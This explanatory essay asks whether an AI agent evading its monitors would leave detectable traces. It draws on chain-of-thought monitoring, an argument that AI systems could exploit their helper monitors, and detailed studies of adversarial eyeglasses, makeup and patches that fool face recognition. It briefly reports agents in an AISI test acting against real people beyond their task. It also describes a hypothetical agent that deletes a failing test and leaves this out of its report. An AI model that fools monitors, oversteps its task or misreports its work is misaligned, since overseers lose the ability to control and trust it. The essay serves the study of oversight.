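# Does evading AI oversight leave traces that monitors can detect?

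## Monitors, evasion and what counts as a trace

An AI agent is a language model (a program that generates text, including code) that its developers have connected to tools that let it browse the web, run programs and work through a long task with little supervision. A monitor is a person or program that watches such a system and raises an alarm if something looks wrong. Evasion means acting or appearing so that a monitor fails to flag what its operators set it up to flag. People were evading other automatic monitors, mostly face-recognition cameras, well before anyone deployed AI agents. Since about 2016, researchers have measured how often these attempts succeed and, less often, how strange they look. Their results bear on whether an AI agent would give itself away by trying to evade its monitors. The answer depends largely on who is monitoring the agent and what tools they use.

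### What a monitor of an AI agent reads

Developers monitor agents because they cannot yet guarantee how agents will behave. In 2026, agents in a hacking test run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, took sustained action against real people, which went beyond what the task called for. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists the changes AISI made before resuming them, including tighter limits on internet access and monitoring while tests are running.

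AISI's *Technical primer* (December 2026) defines the monitorability of an AI system as how well people can tell what it is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. A good monitor should catch mistakes, attempts at unauthorised actions and unapproved strategies. Its alarm can then trigger an automatic safeguard or bring in a human reviewer.

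Monitors can look for evidence of evasion in an agent's actions, its output and, for most current models, its chain of thought, the reasoning text written before an answer or action. Suppose a developer asks an agent to repair a program that fails one of its tests. The agent's actions are the commands it issues to open files, edit them and run the test again. Its output is the final message, in which it reports that the test now passes. If the agent deleted the test instead of repairing the program, the deletion is one line among hundreds in the log of actions, and the agent may leave it out of the final message. The chain of thought, however, may contain the plan in plain English. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) holds that reading this text can be far more effective than reading actions and outputs alone. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper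 by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, acknowledges that the method misses some misbehaviour, as does every other known oversight method.

Agents produce far more of this material than people can read, so another model usually reads it. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) describes it as common practice to have a language model review an agent's actions, its chain of thought or both, alongside traditional security and network monitoring.

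### The monitor is a model too

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, describes a problem with using models as monitors. Most plans for making a powerful AI system safe rely on helper models to train or check it. The essay's best guess is that a moderately resourced adversary can exploit any current machine-learning system that does a non-trivial job. If so, the main system may be able to exploit its helpers and defeat the checks.

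The support for the second premise came partly from image classifiers, which were still easy to fool nearly a decade after researchers first described the problem in 2013, and partly from the board game Go. FAR.AI researchers trained an opponent against KataGo, which plays at a superhuman level, using less than 14% of the computing power that went into KataGo. The opponent won 97% of its games, which shows that, at least in Go, a highly capable program can still be vulnerable.

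According to the essay, the danger is greatest when developers use a helper's verdict as the training signal, because training then pushes the main system towards whatever the helper wrongly approves. A helper that only checks the finished system creates much less of this pressure, although some returns if developers retrain and try again whenever a check fails.

In March 2023 this argument was mostly about future arrangements. By November 2026, *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) described AI monitors, often built from a developer's own internal models, as the main oversight of agents inside AI companies. Relying on a fallible overseer is now normal. But the argument shows only that some behaviour would get past the monitor, not whether that behaviour would look odd to anyone else. According to the essay, people inspecting by hand might catch an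 exploit but could easily miss one that is subtle or rare.

### Adversarial examples, dodging and impersonation

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model misjudges it. The alteration is called a perturbation. *Invisible Mask* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2018) describes a well-known case in which researchers worked out where to put stickers on a stop sign so that a neural network classified it as a speed limit sign, although a human driver would still stop.

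Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, give the standard definition of an adversarial example. Let C(x) be the label that a classifier assigns to an ordinary image x. An altered image x′ is an adversarial example if x′ is close to x and C(x′) differs from C(x). Researchers measure closeness by the number of pixels that changed, the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between the two images, or the largest change to any one pixel. These measures all approximate whether the images look the same to a person, which is harder to compute.

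An attacker who can edit the image file may change every pixel by a tiny amount. Someone standing in front of a camera can't do that, and has to change an object instead. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, write the result as

x′ = (1 − M) · x + M · p

where p is the pattern and M is a mask, equal to 1 where the pattern sits and 0 everywhere else. An adversarial patch is a pattern of this kind in its plainest form, a visible print that covers one area. The formula puts no limit on how far the pattern may depart from what it covers, so a patch can be as garish as it likes. This is why conspicuousness became a research topic for physical attacks in particular.

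Face recognition software turns a photo of a face into a list of numbers and reports a match if the distance between that list and one on file falls below a threshold. An evader can have one of two goals. In dodging, they want the system to recognise anyone but them, so they have to push the distance to their own stored photo above the threshold. In impersonation, they want to match a specific other person, so they have to bring the distance to that person's photo below the threshold.

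Impersonating someone is harder than dodging face recognition. In 2018, Zhou and colleagues tried both by shining infrared light on a face. The system they tested matched two faces if their distance, a measure of how different they look, was below 1.242. For dodging, they used enough light to stop the software from finding a face in any frame of a five-second clip of one experimenter. For impersonation, they first had a computer search for a workable pattern of light. The search succeeded for about three in four targets who already looked fairly like the attacker (a distance of up to 1.4), but for fewer than one in five at distances between 1.55 and 1.7.

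### What "leaves a trace" can mean

A trace is anything an evasion attempt leaves in the record that ordinary behaviour would leave less often or not at all. If an attempt succeeds, the monitor it targeted has by definition missed it. Claims that evasion leaves traces are therefore about some other check of the same events, and people mean at least four different checks.

In the simplest case, an onlooker notices the attempt to evade oversight. An attempt is conspicuous if someone without special tools is likely to spot it, as they would the only person in a crowd wearing a veil.

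A second possibility is that a detector flags the evasion attempt. In this literature, a detector is a program whose only task is to distinguish evasion attempts from ordinary inputs, one case at a time. It may respond to features that mean nothing to a person.

A trace may also appear only across many cases. A single toss can't show that a coin lands heads 51% of the time. Over 40,000 tosses, though, that coin should give about 20,400 heads, while a fair coin should give 20,000, give or take a hundred or so, which makes the bias clear. Similarly, an agent could take no action that looks wrong by itself and still do certain things more or less often than a well-behaved agent. A statistical test over many cases can detect this difference, though it may not show which cases were the bad ones.

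Finally, an investigator with time, stored records and a reason to look may find the evidence afterwards. AISI treats this kind of investigation as a separate part of oversight, alongside auditing models before release and monitoring them in use. The difference matters for face recognition too. *SoK* (Wenger, Shan and colleagues, 2021) reviews tools that help people avoid face recognition and points out that the tools' designers had mass surveillance in mind. The tools would probably fail against someone who hires a private investigator to look for one particular person.

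An attempt to evade facial recognition can be inconspicuous to people nearby but detectable in the camera's recording. Humans see wavelengths between 380 and 780 nanometres, while most digital cameras respond to anything from 200 to 1,100, according to earlier work cited in *Adversarial Attack on Facial Recognition using Visible Light* (2020). Zhou and colleagues used 850-nanometre infrared lamps small enough to fit under the peak of a cap. A passer-by would have seen a person in a cap with some tiny, nearly transparent lenses on it. The camera recorded light purple spots on the face, because the parts of its sensor meant for blue light respond most strongly to infrared and those meant for green respond least. The spots caused the recognition software to make errors. However, a program the researchers had written to help position the lamps could already find the spots in the image, and they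 proposed using it as a defence.

Anyone replaying the footage would also have had a fair chance of noticing the spots, but the paper's scenario assumes that the police search their video with face recognition rather than by hand. Some high-end cameras filter out infrared, which would remove the spots and defeat the evasion. Most surveillance cameras can't use such a filter because they need infrared to work at night.

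More recent work has found the same split. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025), researchers projected infrared patterns onto traffic signs, imperceptibly to people, and also built a detector that reached an F1-score of up to 99%. (The F1-score combines the share of attacks that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.)

### Detection rates, and what the evader knows

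A detector can catch every evasion attempt by flagging everything, so the definition of "detectable" has to account for false alarms. Most detectors score each case and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold the operator chooses. The detection rate is the share of evasion attempts flagged, and the false-alarm rate is the share of ordinary cases flagged. Lowering the threshold raises both. An attempt is detectable if some test distinguishes it from ordinary cases at a false-alarm rate the operator can accept.

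In 2017, Carlini and Wagner used small colour photographs to test two detectors that other researchers had trained to recognise adversarial examples. To catch 70% of the altered images, the detectors had to flag 40% of the ordinary ones. Flagging 40% of all images at random would have caught 40% of the altered ones, so the detectors did pick up some signal, but too little to act on, especially where real attempts are rare. The infrared detector of 2025 did far better, but on a much narrower task.

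The same authors insist on a further question, which is what the evader knew. They distinguish three levels:

- **Unaware of the detector.** The evader sets out to fool the main model and takes no steps against a detector. Carlini and Wagner regard this as the minimum test, one that any detector should pass easily.
- **Aware of its type.** The evader knows what kind of detector is in use and how its makers trained it, but does not have the trained detector itself. They can build a substitute, practise on that, and hope that what works on the copy works on the original.
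- **In full possession of it.** The evader has the detector's internal parameters and can search directly for an input that passes both the main model and the detector.

An evader at either of the last two levels is an adaptive evader, who also designs the attempt to get past the detector. A detection rate measured against an unaware evader is weak evidence of the rate against an adaptive one. FAR.AI's essay applies a similar scale to AI systems and their overseers. At the low end, the main system has only a general idea of how people might test it. Further up, it can send queries to the helper and study the answers. At the top, it has the helper's weights and source code.

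### Three views

There are roughly three views on whether evasion leaves detectable traces. The first is that it does, because fooling a monitor takes behaviour so unusual that a person or program will detect it. The second is that evasion can pass as ordinary behaviour, because an evader who treats looking normal as part of the task can usually fool the monitor and look normal too. The third is that it depends on what information the monitor has and the evader lacks, such as which detector is running or what a second camera records.

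These positions on AI are reconstructions. Most of the evidence for them comes from papers on cameras and image classifiers that don't discuss AI oversight, though FAR.AI's essay does draw the connection to it.

Computer vision is the usual comparison because researchers there have measured both how often attacks succeed and how they look to people, a combination that is rare elsewhere. The common measure of success is the attack success rate, the share of adversarial examples that the model gets wrong. *Adversarial Infrared Geometry* (2024) describes earlier work on appearance, in which researchers used an image generator trained on real pictures to produce natural-looking patches, and human judges found these more natural than older designs.

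Zhou and colleagues dismissed an earlier invention, eyeglass frames that fool face recognition, as "cool but also conspicuous" and called their own cap inconspicuous, but they did not survey onlookers about either.

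## The case that evasion shows: eyeglasses that fool face recognition

Someone who wants to fool a monitor usually has other goals too. An AI agent that set out to do something its developer had forbidden would also have to finish enough of its assigned task to avoid questions. Its action log and final message would have to look ordinary, and so would its chain of thought if a monitor reads it. Each requirement rules out some ways of proceeding. According to the view that evasion shows, once there are enough requirements, no way of meeting them all still looks normal.

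Part of this argument follows from logic alone. Let S be the set of options that meet the evader's current demands, and let N(s) measure how normal option s looks. The best the evader can do is the maximum of N over S. A further demand narrows S to a subset, whose maximum can't be higher. So if the evader searches thoroughly, an extra demand never makes the best option look more normal. It may not make it look less normal either, because if thousands of options in S tie for most normal, the evader can lose most of them and still have one that looks just as normal.

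How much each demand costs is therefore something to measure, and one research group did so with eyeglasses. Its papers don't discuss AI oversight.

### A pattern with several jobs

In *Accessorize to a Crime* (October 2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues set out to fool face recognition without alerting bystanders or a guard watching the camera feed. They argued that an evader who looks normal can pass a casual check and plausibly blame the software for any failure to recognise them.

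When the evader controls the image file, these goals barely conflict. The researchers altered photos of celebrities by an average of 1.7 steps per pixel across the face, on a colour scale from 0 to 255. Every attempt at dodging or impersonation worked, and a person would probably have seen no difference. Nobody could wear such a pattern, though, because printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9 steps per pixel, more than ten times the size of the alteration.

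So the demand that evasion work in front of a camera had already ruled out the invisible option. The researchers moved the alteration to something people wear anyway, a pair of thick-rimmed glasses whose frames cover about 6.5% of the image, and let the colours there change as much as necessary. They assumed an evader in full possession of the recognition software. To impersonate a target t, a computer searched for the pattern of colours p that minimised

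Σ L(x, p, t) + 0.15 · TV(p) + 0.25 · NPS(p)

The sum runs over a set of photos x of the wearer, so that the pattern does not depend on one exact pose. L is low when the software classifies the wearer, in frames coloured p, as the target with high confidence. For dodging, the researchers used the wearer's own identity as the target and reversed the sign, which makes the software less likely to identify the wearer correctly.

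TV stands for total variation, which adds up the differences in colour between neighbouring pixels and is low for smooth patterns. Smooth patterns look more natural, because colours in natural images mostly change gradually. They also help fool the face recognition system, because cameras are unlikely to capture abrupt jumps in colour accurately. NPS stands for non-printability score. For each pixel, it multiplies the distances between that pixel's colour and each of 30 colours the printer can produce, so the product is close to zero if the pixel's colour is near any of them.

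The weights 0.15 and 0.25 set how much deception the search trades for smoothness and printability. No term in the formula measures whether a person would take the result for an ordinary pair of glasses. The smoothness term comes closest, but it later proved to be a poor substitute.

Three of the researchers printed frames at about 22 cents each, stuck them onto real glasses and tested them against two recognition systems. Five of the six dodging attempts worked in at least 97% of images. In the sixth, the ordinary-sized frames failed in every image. The wearer, Mahmood Sharif, was the only person in that system's training photos who wore glasses, and the researchers suspected that the software had come to associate glasses with him. Enlarging the frames to 10% of the picture let him avoid recognition in 80% of images but made them more conspicuous, which illustrates the view that evasion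 leaves traces.

Impersonation was less reliable. A 41-year-old man passed as the actress Milla Jovovich in 88% of images, but a 24-year-old woman passed as the 79-year-old Colin Powell in only 16%.

A second experiment showed the same conflict. The researchers altered only image files, trying to stop software from detecting a face at all. This took an average change of 16 steps per pixel, enough in some cases to attract attention. Adding accessories first, including a blond wig, a winter hat and black paint under the eyes, reduced the average to 3, but these could also be conspicuous in some settings.

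The researchers conceded that they had not measured conspicuousness. They wrote that it is subjective and that only a study with human participants could measure it adequately.

### Learning what ordinary frames look like

The same group ran such a study for its next design, described in *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2019). Nobody can write a formula for "inconspicuous", so the group had tried several rules of thumb, including starting from a solid colour and adjusting it gradually until the software failed, and requiring symmetrical or repeating patterns. Neither of these worked well, partly because real frames aren't necessarily symmetrical.

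They used examples instead of a rule. From 26,520 images found in a web search, they kept 8,340 clean pictures of eyeglasses and copied the colours and textures onto one standard frame shape, adjusting the colours to what their printer could produce. They then trained two neural networks against each other. The generator turns a list of 25 random numbers into a picture of a frame. The discriminator is trained to score real frames close to 1 and the generator's frames close to 0. As the discriminator improves, the generator has to produce more realistic frames to get a high score.

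This much produces ordinary-looking glasses that fool nobody. The researchers then added the face recognition network, which stays fixed. Each time they updated the generator, they calculated two directions in which its output could move: d_real, towards frames that the discriminator scores as real, and d_fool, towards frames that make the recognition software err. They scaled the two to the same length and combined them:

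d = κ · d_real + (1 − κ) · d_fool

The weight κ (kappa) ranges from 0, where only deception counts, to 1, where only realism does. After trying a range of values, the researchers chose 0.25, which puts three quarters of the weight on deception. They stopped training as soon as the frames worked, and after one pass through the data at most, because longer runs produced frames that no longer looked normal. Limiting training to protect appearances also fits the first view.

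### How well the new frames worked

Three of the researchers wore printed frames and moved their heads in front of a camera, and the team ran the video stills through four recognition systems. On average, the software failed to recognise the wearer in 97% of stills with the new frames and 67% with frames made by the 2016 method. The p-value was 0.03, meaning that a gap at least this large would occur about 3% of the time if the two methods were equally good. For impersonation, the success rates were about 70% and 31% (p < 0.01), although the researchers sometimes tried as many as four targets before finding one that worked.

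Nearly all of the gap in dodging comes from one wearer, again Sharif. The older frames never fooled three of the four systems in his stills and fooled the fourth in 36% of them, while the new frames succeeded in 81% to 100%. For the other two wearers, the older frames already had an average success rate of about 95%, compared with about 99% for the new ones.

The researchers also trained a detector on ordinary and altered photos of each of 170 people, using a design that had done well in earlier tests. When tested on 20 other people, it flagged every altered photo and no ordinary ones (100% recall and 100% precision). But the evaders who made the altered photos in this test did not take the detector into account.

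The detector offered almost no protection once the researchers also trained the generator to fool it. In tests on image files, dodging still worked every time. Impersonation worked in every attempt against the smaller system and in 90% of attempts against the larger one, compared with 88% without a detector. Other detectors had already failed against adaptive evaders in 2017. A defender of the first view could still reply that getting past the detector must have put the evader at a disadvantage in some other way, and the user study allows a test of that.

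### What 301 people saw

Sharif and colleagues recruited 301 people in the United States through an online service and told them that the researchers were developing an algorithm for designing eyeglass patterns. Each person saw 15 real frames and 15 attack frames in random order, all of the same shape, and labelled each one as real or algorithmically generated. An earlier version of the work, *Adversarial Generative Nets* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2018), includes a similar study of 353 people who saw ten frames of each kind.

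The table gives the share of frames that participants marked as real. "Digital" frames only had to work when pasted into an image file, while "physical" ones had to work when printed and worn.

| Comparison | 2019 paper | p-value | 2018 paper | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real frames vs new attack frames | 61% vs 47% | <0.01 | 60% vs 47% | <0.01 |
| New attack frames vs 2016 method | 49% vs 31% (digital only) | <0.01 | 47% vs 41% (all) | <0.01 |
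| Digital vs physical | 49% vs 45% | 0.26 | 51% vs 43% | 0.05 |
| No detector to fool vs a detector to fool | 49% vs 43% | 0.02 | 51% vs 42% | <0.01 |
| Design for one wearer vs design for many | 52% vs 38% | <0.01 | 56% vs 40% | <0.01 |

In both studies, every difference is in the direction the first view predicts. Sharif and colleagues write that "the more difficult the attack, the bigger the impact on conspicuousness".

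The hardest requirement was that one design work for many wearers. When the researchers trained a generator on a large group of people, it produced patterns that didn't resemble real glasses. They had to split the group into clusters of ten people with similar faces and train a separate generator for each cluster, and even then participants marked only 38% of the frames as real. Still, ten designs made from photos of 100 people let more than 90% of everyone else evade recognition.

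People took the frames for real less often when the frames also had to fool a detector, by 6 percentage points in the 2019 study and 9 in the earlier one. So the detector did some good even after the evaders had beaten it. The effect of printing the frames is less clear. The 4-point difference in the 2019 study could easily be chance, and the 8-point difference in the earlier one is borderline. Each comparison also adds only one demand, so we can only guess whether the effects add up when an evader faces all the demands together.

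The papers report these gaps as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The odds that a participant marked a real frame as real were 61/39, or about 1.56. For a new attack frame, they were 47/53, or about 0.89. The ratio of the two is about 1.76 (the paper has 1.71, presumably from unrounded figures). In a note in the 2019 paper, the researchers took this to mean that real frames were 1.71 times as likely as new attack frames to be marked as real, but they were only about 1.3 times as likely (61/47). The table note in the 2018 paper is correct, but the researchers made the same mistake in that paper's main text. They took an odds ratio of 1.33 between the new frames and the older ones to mean that people marked the new ones as real 1.33 times as often, although 47% is only about 1.15 times 41%.

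### What an onlooker could do with this

A guard who judged as well as the average participant and reported everyone whose glasses looked fake would catch 53% of evaders wearing the new frames and accuse 39% of innocent wearers. Reporting 39% of people at random would catch 39% of evaders, 14 percentage points fewer.

How useful that is depends on the base rate, the share of cases that are evasion attempts. If it is one in 1,000, then 100 out of 100,000 people wearing glasses are evaders. The guard would report 53 of them along with about 39,000 innocent people, so about one report in 740 would be correct. The guard would catch 69% of evaders wearing the 2016 designs, judging by the digital versions, but almost all of the reports would still be wrong.

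The gap between real and attack frames is nevertheless well established, because the 301 participants gave about 4,500 verdicts on each kind. This trace appears only across many cases. Someone with thousands of verdicts could tell that a crowd contained too many odd-looking glasses, but a single verdict of "fake" raises the odds that a given wearer is an evader by a factor of only about 1.4.

A real guard might do worse or better than the one in this example. Participants knew that some of the frames came from an algorithm and were looking for them, which people in the street are not. On the other hand, the "real" frames were flat drawings with textures copied from photographs, which may be why participants rejected so many of them. They would probably have rejected fewer photographs of real glasses, and a paper print stuck to a plastic frame might look stranger in person than in a drawing.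 Suspecting that an algorithm designed the glasses is also very different from suspecting that the wearer is hiding from the camera. Most people who noticed the glasses might just conclude that the wearer had unusual taste.

### The evader picks the best pair

These percentages are averages, and an evader needs only one pair that looks real. Sharif and colleagues found that participants marked the top half of the real frames as real at least 60% of the time. The top 26% of the digital attack frames and the top 14% of the physical ones also met that threshold. In the 2018 paper, those last two shares were 30% and 10%.

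In their tests, the researchers drew 48 designs from each trained generator and wore the one that fooled the software best. If they had chosen by looks instead, and 14% of the designs had looked good enough, they would have had six or seven to choose from. This estimate is optimistic, since designs from one generator may resemble each other and the best-looking one may be less effective. Some of the top-rated frames were also probably rated highly by chance. Still, an evader can choose among designs, and the study's averages don't reflect that.

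A program can also do the choosing in place of a panel of human judges. In a side experiment on handwritten digits, the researchers produced 600,000 images and kept the 8% that digit-reading software misread. A program then scored those for realism and legibility, and the researchers kept the top tenth, about 5,000 images.

The case that evasion shows has a real weakness here. The logical part of the argument is about the best option evaders have left after each new demand, whereas the study measured the average option. The average fell from 49% to 43% when evaders also had to fool a detector, but their best frame may have been just as good.

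The 2019 frames also beat the 2016 ones at both deception and realism. A trade-off between two goals reflects what one search method can find, and a better method can improve on both. To make frames from the older method less noticeable, the researchers limited how far each pixel's colour could move from its starting point. A tight limit cut the success of dodging to between 37% and 85%, depending on the recognition system. A looser limit restored it, but participants marked those frames as real only 30% of the time, no better than with no limit. Anyone who had tested only this approach would have concluded that making the frames look normal greatly reduced their ability to deceive.

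A monitor's operators can also avoid having to judge what looks normal. In the earlier version of the work, Sharif and colleagues reported their findings to the US Transportation Security Administration and suggested that travellers remove glasses, hats and possibly jewellery before face recognition. Removing the glasses defeats the attack however normal the frames look.

### Since 2019

Researchers still face a conflict between making an attack effective and making it inconspicuous. *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022), a survey, describes a trade-off between how easily people can identify a patch and how well it works. Printed glasses can fool cameras that recognise faces in near-infrared light, but *Human-Imperceptible Physical Adversarial Attack for NIR Face Recognition Models* (2025) notes that these glasses look conspicuous in visible light.

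Altered images have become much harder to spot when the evader controls the image file. *IAP* (2025) reports a test in which 28 people with a background in machine learning saw pairs of images, one ordinary and one altered. They picked out the altered image 94.5% of the time when it came from an older method and 4.2% of the time when it came from the new one. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2020) reports a test with 130 people in which a loud patch passed as natural 19% of the time and a naturally styled pattern 80.7%. The 2025 result is consistent with the eyeglass findings, because its patches never had to work after being printed and then filmed on a moving head. The 2016 eyeglasses did, which forced the researchers to use a visible pattern.

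Evaders who rely on wearable objects also have to make them, a step that laboratory tests tend to skip. A more recent paper with the same title, *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026), reports that adversarial glasses and stickers have achieved significant results but are sensitive to how the camera captures the scene, and that ordinary users may struggle to make good enough copies.

*Face De-Identification* (Wei, Yu and Zhao, 2026) surveys 112 methods for hiding a face's identity. According to the survey, a wearable or projected disguise must be possible to make, work from different angles and in different light, not attract too much attention, and remain effective after the camera processes the image. Wei, Yu and Zhao find that the field still lacks measures of stealth that match human perception. Even for disguises designed to be inconspicuous, the evidence of stealth is largely qualitative argument.

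## The case that evasion can pass as ordinary: makeup, clothing and patches

A defender of the second view could start from the eyeglass study, in which people took 39% of the real frames for fakes. A guard can't stop that many innocent people, so the guard has to let through many people who look odd, and an evader can be one of them.

A monitor has to tolerate some appearances because innocent people have them too, and an evader needs only one of these that also defeats the monitor. Adding to the appearances a monitor must tolerate never reduces the evader's options and often increases them. Proponents of the second view can therefore accept that every new demand on an evader rules out some options. They hold that some will remain where people vary as much as they do in makeup or clothing.

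What looks ordinary can also change. Wei and colleagues note that the COVID-19 pandemic made face masks normal, and that researchers then began printing adversarial patterns on them. Other researchers have used medical bandages.

AI agents' work also varies. Two honest agents repairing the same program may open different files and run the tests in different orders, and either may skip a check by mistake. A monitor that flagged every skipped check would flag plenty of honest work. The papers on makeup and patches don't discuss AI oversight, though.

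### Designs that anyone can see

The earliest designs were not meant to look ordinary. In *CV Dazzle*, Adam Harvey describes a style of makeup and hair that began as his master's thesis at New York University in 2010. The name comes from the bold paint that hid the size and heading of warships in the First World War. Harvey designed the style to defeat Viola-Jones, then the standard program for finding faces in images. The program detects a face by its usual arrangement of light and dark areas, such as two dark, symmetrical eye regions, and Harvey used makeup and hair to reverse some of these areas. If the program finds no face, it passes nothing on for recognition. Four of the five original looks got past all four versions of the program that Harvey tried, and the fifth got past three.

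Harvey wanted wearers to remain visible to people. The project responded to computer surveillance, which works remotely and on a huge scale, so it mattered little if passers-by stared, and the style could pass as fashion.

The makers of printed patches accepted conspicuous designs for a different reason. Brown and colleagues' adversarial patch of 2017 was a printed sticker. In 2019, Thys and colleagues designed a cardboard one for people to hold so that object-detection software, which locates people and things in an image, would miss them. According to Hu, Kung and colleagues (2021), in *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors*, most designers in this period cared mainly about how well an attack worked. Strengthening the pattern was the most direct way to improve an attack, and the designers' methods put no limit on its appearance, so the patches had bright, saturated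 colours and strange shapes. When Hu and colleagues showed one of Thys's patches to 24 people, two said it looked natural.

### Makeup in a corridor

Guetta, Shabtai and colleagues (2021), in *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup*, set out to evade face recognition with makeup that looks ordinary. They considered places such as airports, where cameras compare passers-by with a list of wanted people. Staff there can ask travellers to take off hats and glasses, but cannot reasonably ask everyone to wash their face.

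The evader in this scenario has no access to the airport's software and prepares with a stand-in, a recognition program called FaceNet. The researchers took a photo of the evader's bare face and computed a heat map of how strongly small changes in each area would affect the photo's similarity to other photos of the same person and to photos of someone else. They then used a virtual makeup tool to add makeup to the area with the strongest effect and checked whether FaceNet still recognised the face. If it did, they repeated the process with a new heat map.

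They used only everyday colours and conventional techniques, such as eyeshadow, blush, lipstick, contouring and reshaping the eyebrows. They stopped as soon as FaceNet failed, because each extra round would have made the makeup heavier. A makeup artist then copied the result onto the person's real face.

Ten men and ten women aged 20 to 28 took part. Each walked down a corridor three times, once without makeup, once with the chosen makeup and once with makeup in random places. The random makeup was at least as intense as the chosen makeup. Two cameras with different angles and lighting recorded the walks and fed a different recognition program from the one used in preparation.

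In frames where the software found a face, it recognised the walker 47.57% of the time without makeup, 33.73% with random makeup and 1.22% with chosen makeup. The chosen makeup worked about equally well for women (recognised in 0.90% of these frames) and men (1.53%).

This is the best single result for the second view, but the paper's claim that the makeup looked natural was not tested on onlookers. The only related measure is a colourfulness score for the digital makeup, which was no higher for the chosen makeup (2.64 on average) than for the random makeup (2.85). Nobody rated how natural the random makeup looked either. Half of the participants were men, and in many places people would notice contouring and lipstick more readily on a man than on a woman.

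### What a failed match proves

A failed match is only weak evidence of evasion if people also wear makeup for innocent reasons. In a single frame, the software failed to recognise a bare-faced walker 52% of the time, a walker wearing random makeup 66% of the time and a walker wearing makeup chosen to evade it 99% of the time. If the only alternative explanation is innocent makeup, and random makeup is a fair stand-in for it, one failed frame raises the odds of evasion by a factor of about 1.5.

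Evasion is even harder to detect when the system checks faces against a list of wanted people. Nearly everyone who walks past fails to match in every frame because they aren't on the list, so a wanted person who evades the system successfully gets the same result as a stranger.

A door that opens only for employees is different, because every employee should match and a guard can question anyone who doesn't. Some of the people questioned would simply be wearing makeup, but perhaps not many. In still photos taken from the front, random makeup never prevented recognition. In the corridor, the system raised an alarm once it had recognised someone in seven frames, and the results for individual walkers suggest that most people with random makeup still set it off. It would be unusual for the software to fail to recognise an employee throughout an entire walk.

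The drop from 48% to 34% is an average over only 20 people, who each walked once in each condition. The software recognised at least three of them in more frames when they wore random makeup than when they wore none.

### Patches that look like pictures

Clothing varies even more than makeup, since people wear T-shirts with almost anything on them. Hu and colleagues took advantage of this by making patches that looked like pictures of dogs.

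Like the eyeglass researchers, they used an image generator, but they trained nothing new. They took an existing generator, G, which had learned from a large collection of photographs to turn a list of 120 numbers, z, into a realistic picture. Earlier designers had adjusted the pixels of a patch directly. Hu and colleagues left the generator alone and adjusted the list, looking for a picture P = G(z) that minimised

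L_det + 0.1 · TV(P)

L_det is high when the object-detection software gives a high confidence score to the person wearing the patch. The second term is the total variation from the eyeglass work, which favours smooth pictures. The generator produces every candidate, so each one tends to look like a picture of something.

This only works if the numbers stay close to those used to train the generator, which were random and clustered around zero. The researchers therefore kept every number in the list between −τ and τ. Raising τ gives the search more freedom to find a pattern that fools the software, but makes the pictures less realistic. They usually set τ to 50, a loose limit because the numbers used in training would rarely have gone beyond 3 or 4.

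They then pasted the patches onto people in test photos. In the table, a score of 100 means the software performed as well as it did with no patch, and lower scores mean it missed more people or made more mistakes. The realistic patch in these tests was trained to fool YOLOv2, and Thys's was trained to fool software from the same family.

| Object-detection software | Plain grey square | Realistic patch (Hu) | Thys's patch |
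|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 72.7 | 12.1 | 2.1 |
| YOLOv3 | 74.2 | 43.5 | 22.5 |
| YOLOv4 | 66.5 | 50.6 | 12.9 |
| Faster R-CNN | 61.5 | 52.5 | 39.4 |

Even a grey square lowers the scores by covering part of the person, much as random makeup lowers recognition. The realistic patch lowered them far more than the grey square did against the software it was designed for, and was only moderately worse than Thys's patch. Realism was a bigger disadvantage when the evader had prepared for a different program from the one in use. Against Faster R-CNN, the realistic patch was only nine points better than the grey square.

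Hu and colleagues think that making a patch look natural inevitably makes it somewhat less effective. Object-detection software learns from huge numbers of photos to ignore most natural variation, so the more natural a patch looks, the closer it is to something the software already ignores. In a small test, ten people ranked five patches made with different values of τ by how natural they looked, and the less natural patches worked better.

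If this explanation is right, it is a problem for the second view. Monitors learn mostly from ordinary cases, so they should be hardest to fool within the ordinary range. The overlap between O and E could then be small even when O is large. But the overlap wasn't empty here, since a patch that most people found natural lowered the score to 12, compared with 73 for a grey square.

### How natural is natural enough?

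In the survey that included Thys's patch, 16 of the 24 participants said that one of the realistic patches looked natural, and 18 said the same of another. A separate group of 24 people compared the realistic patches with real pictures. All of them accepted a photograph of a dog as natural, and 15 accepted a patch shown alongside it. The researchers attributed the gap to the generators available at the time and expected better ones to close it.

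As with the eyeglasses, a better method made later patches both more deceptive and more natural-looking. In 2023, researchers started making patches with diffusion models, which produce a picture by gradually removing noise. *Diffusion to Confusion* (2023) reports that its patches fooled every program tested more strongly than earlier naturalistic designs did, and that participants rated them closest to real-world images.

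It is hard to tell how much progress this is, because each group asks people a different question. Hu and colleagues asked for votes. *Natural Adversarial Patch Generation Method Based on Latent Diffusion Model* (2023) states that no suitable measure of naturalness exists and has 30 people score each pattern out of 100. *Patch of Invisibility* (2023) uses ratings from 40 people on a scale from 1 to 7.

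An evader could also settle for a patch that looks natural enough and keep more of the attack's strength. *MVPatch* (2023) describes patches with an adjustable weight on naturalness. Raising the weight increased a computed naturalness score from about 36 to 81 but weakened the attack. In feedback from 20 participants, patches generally looked more natural once the score passed 75, with little further improvement above that.

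Many researchers have claimed that their designs look natural without giving evidence. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 48 papers on physical attacks and found 20 that described their attack as natural or stealthy. Eleven of the 20 reported no experiment to support this claim, and only five tested it on people.

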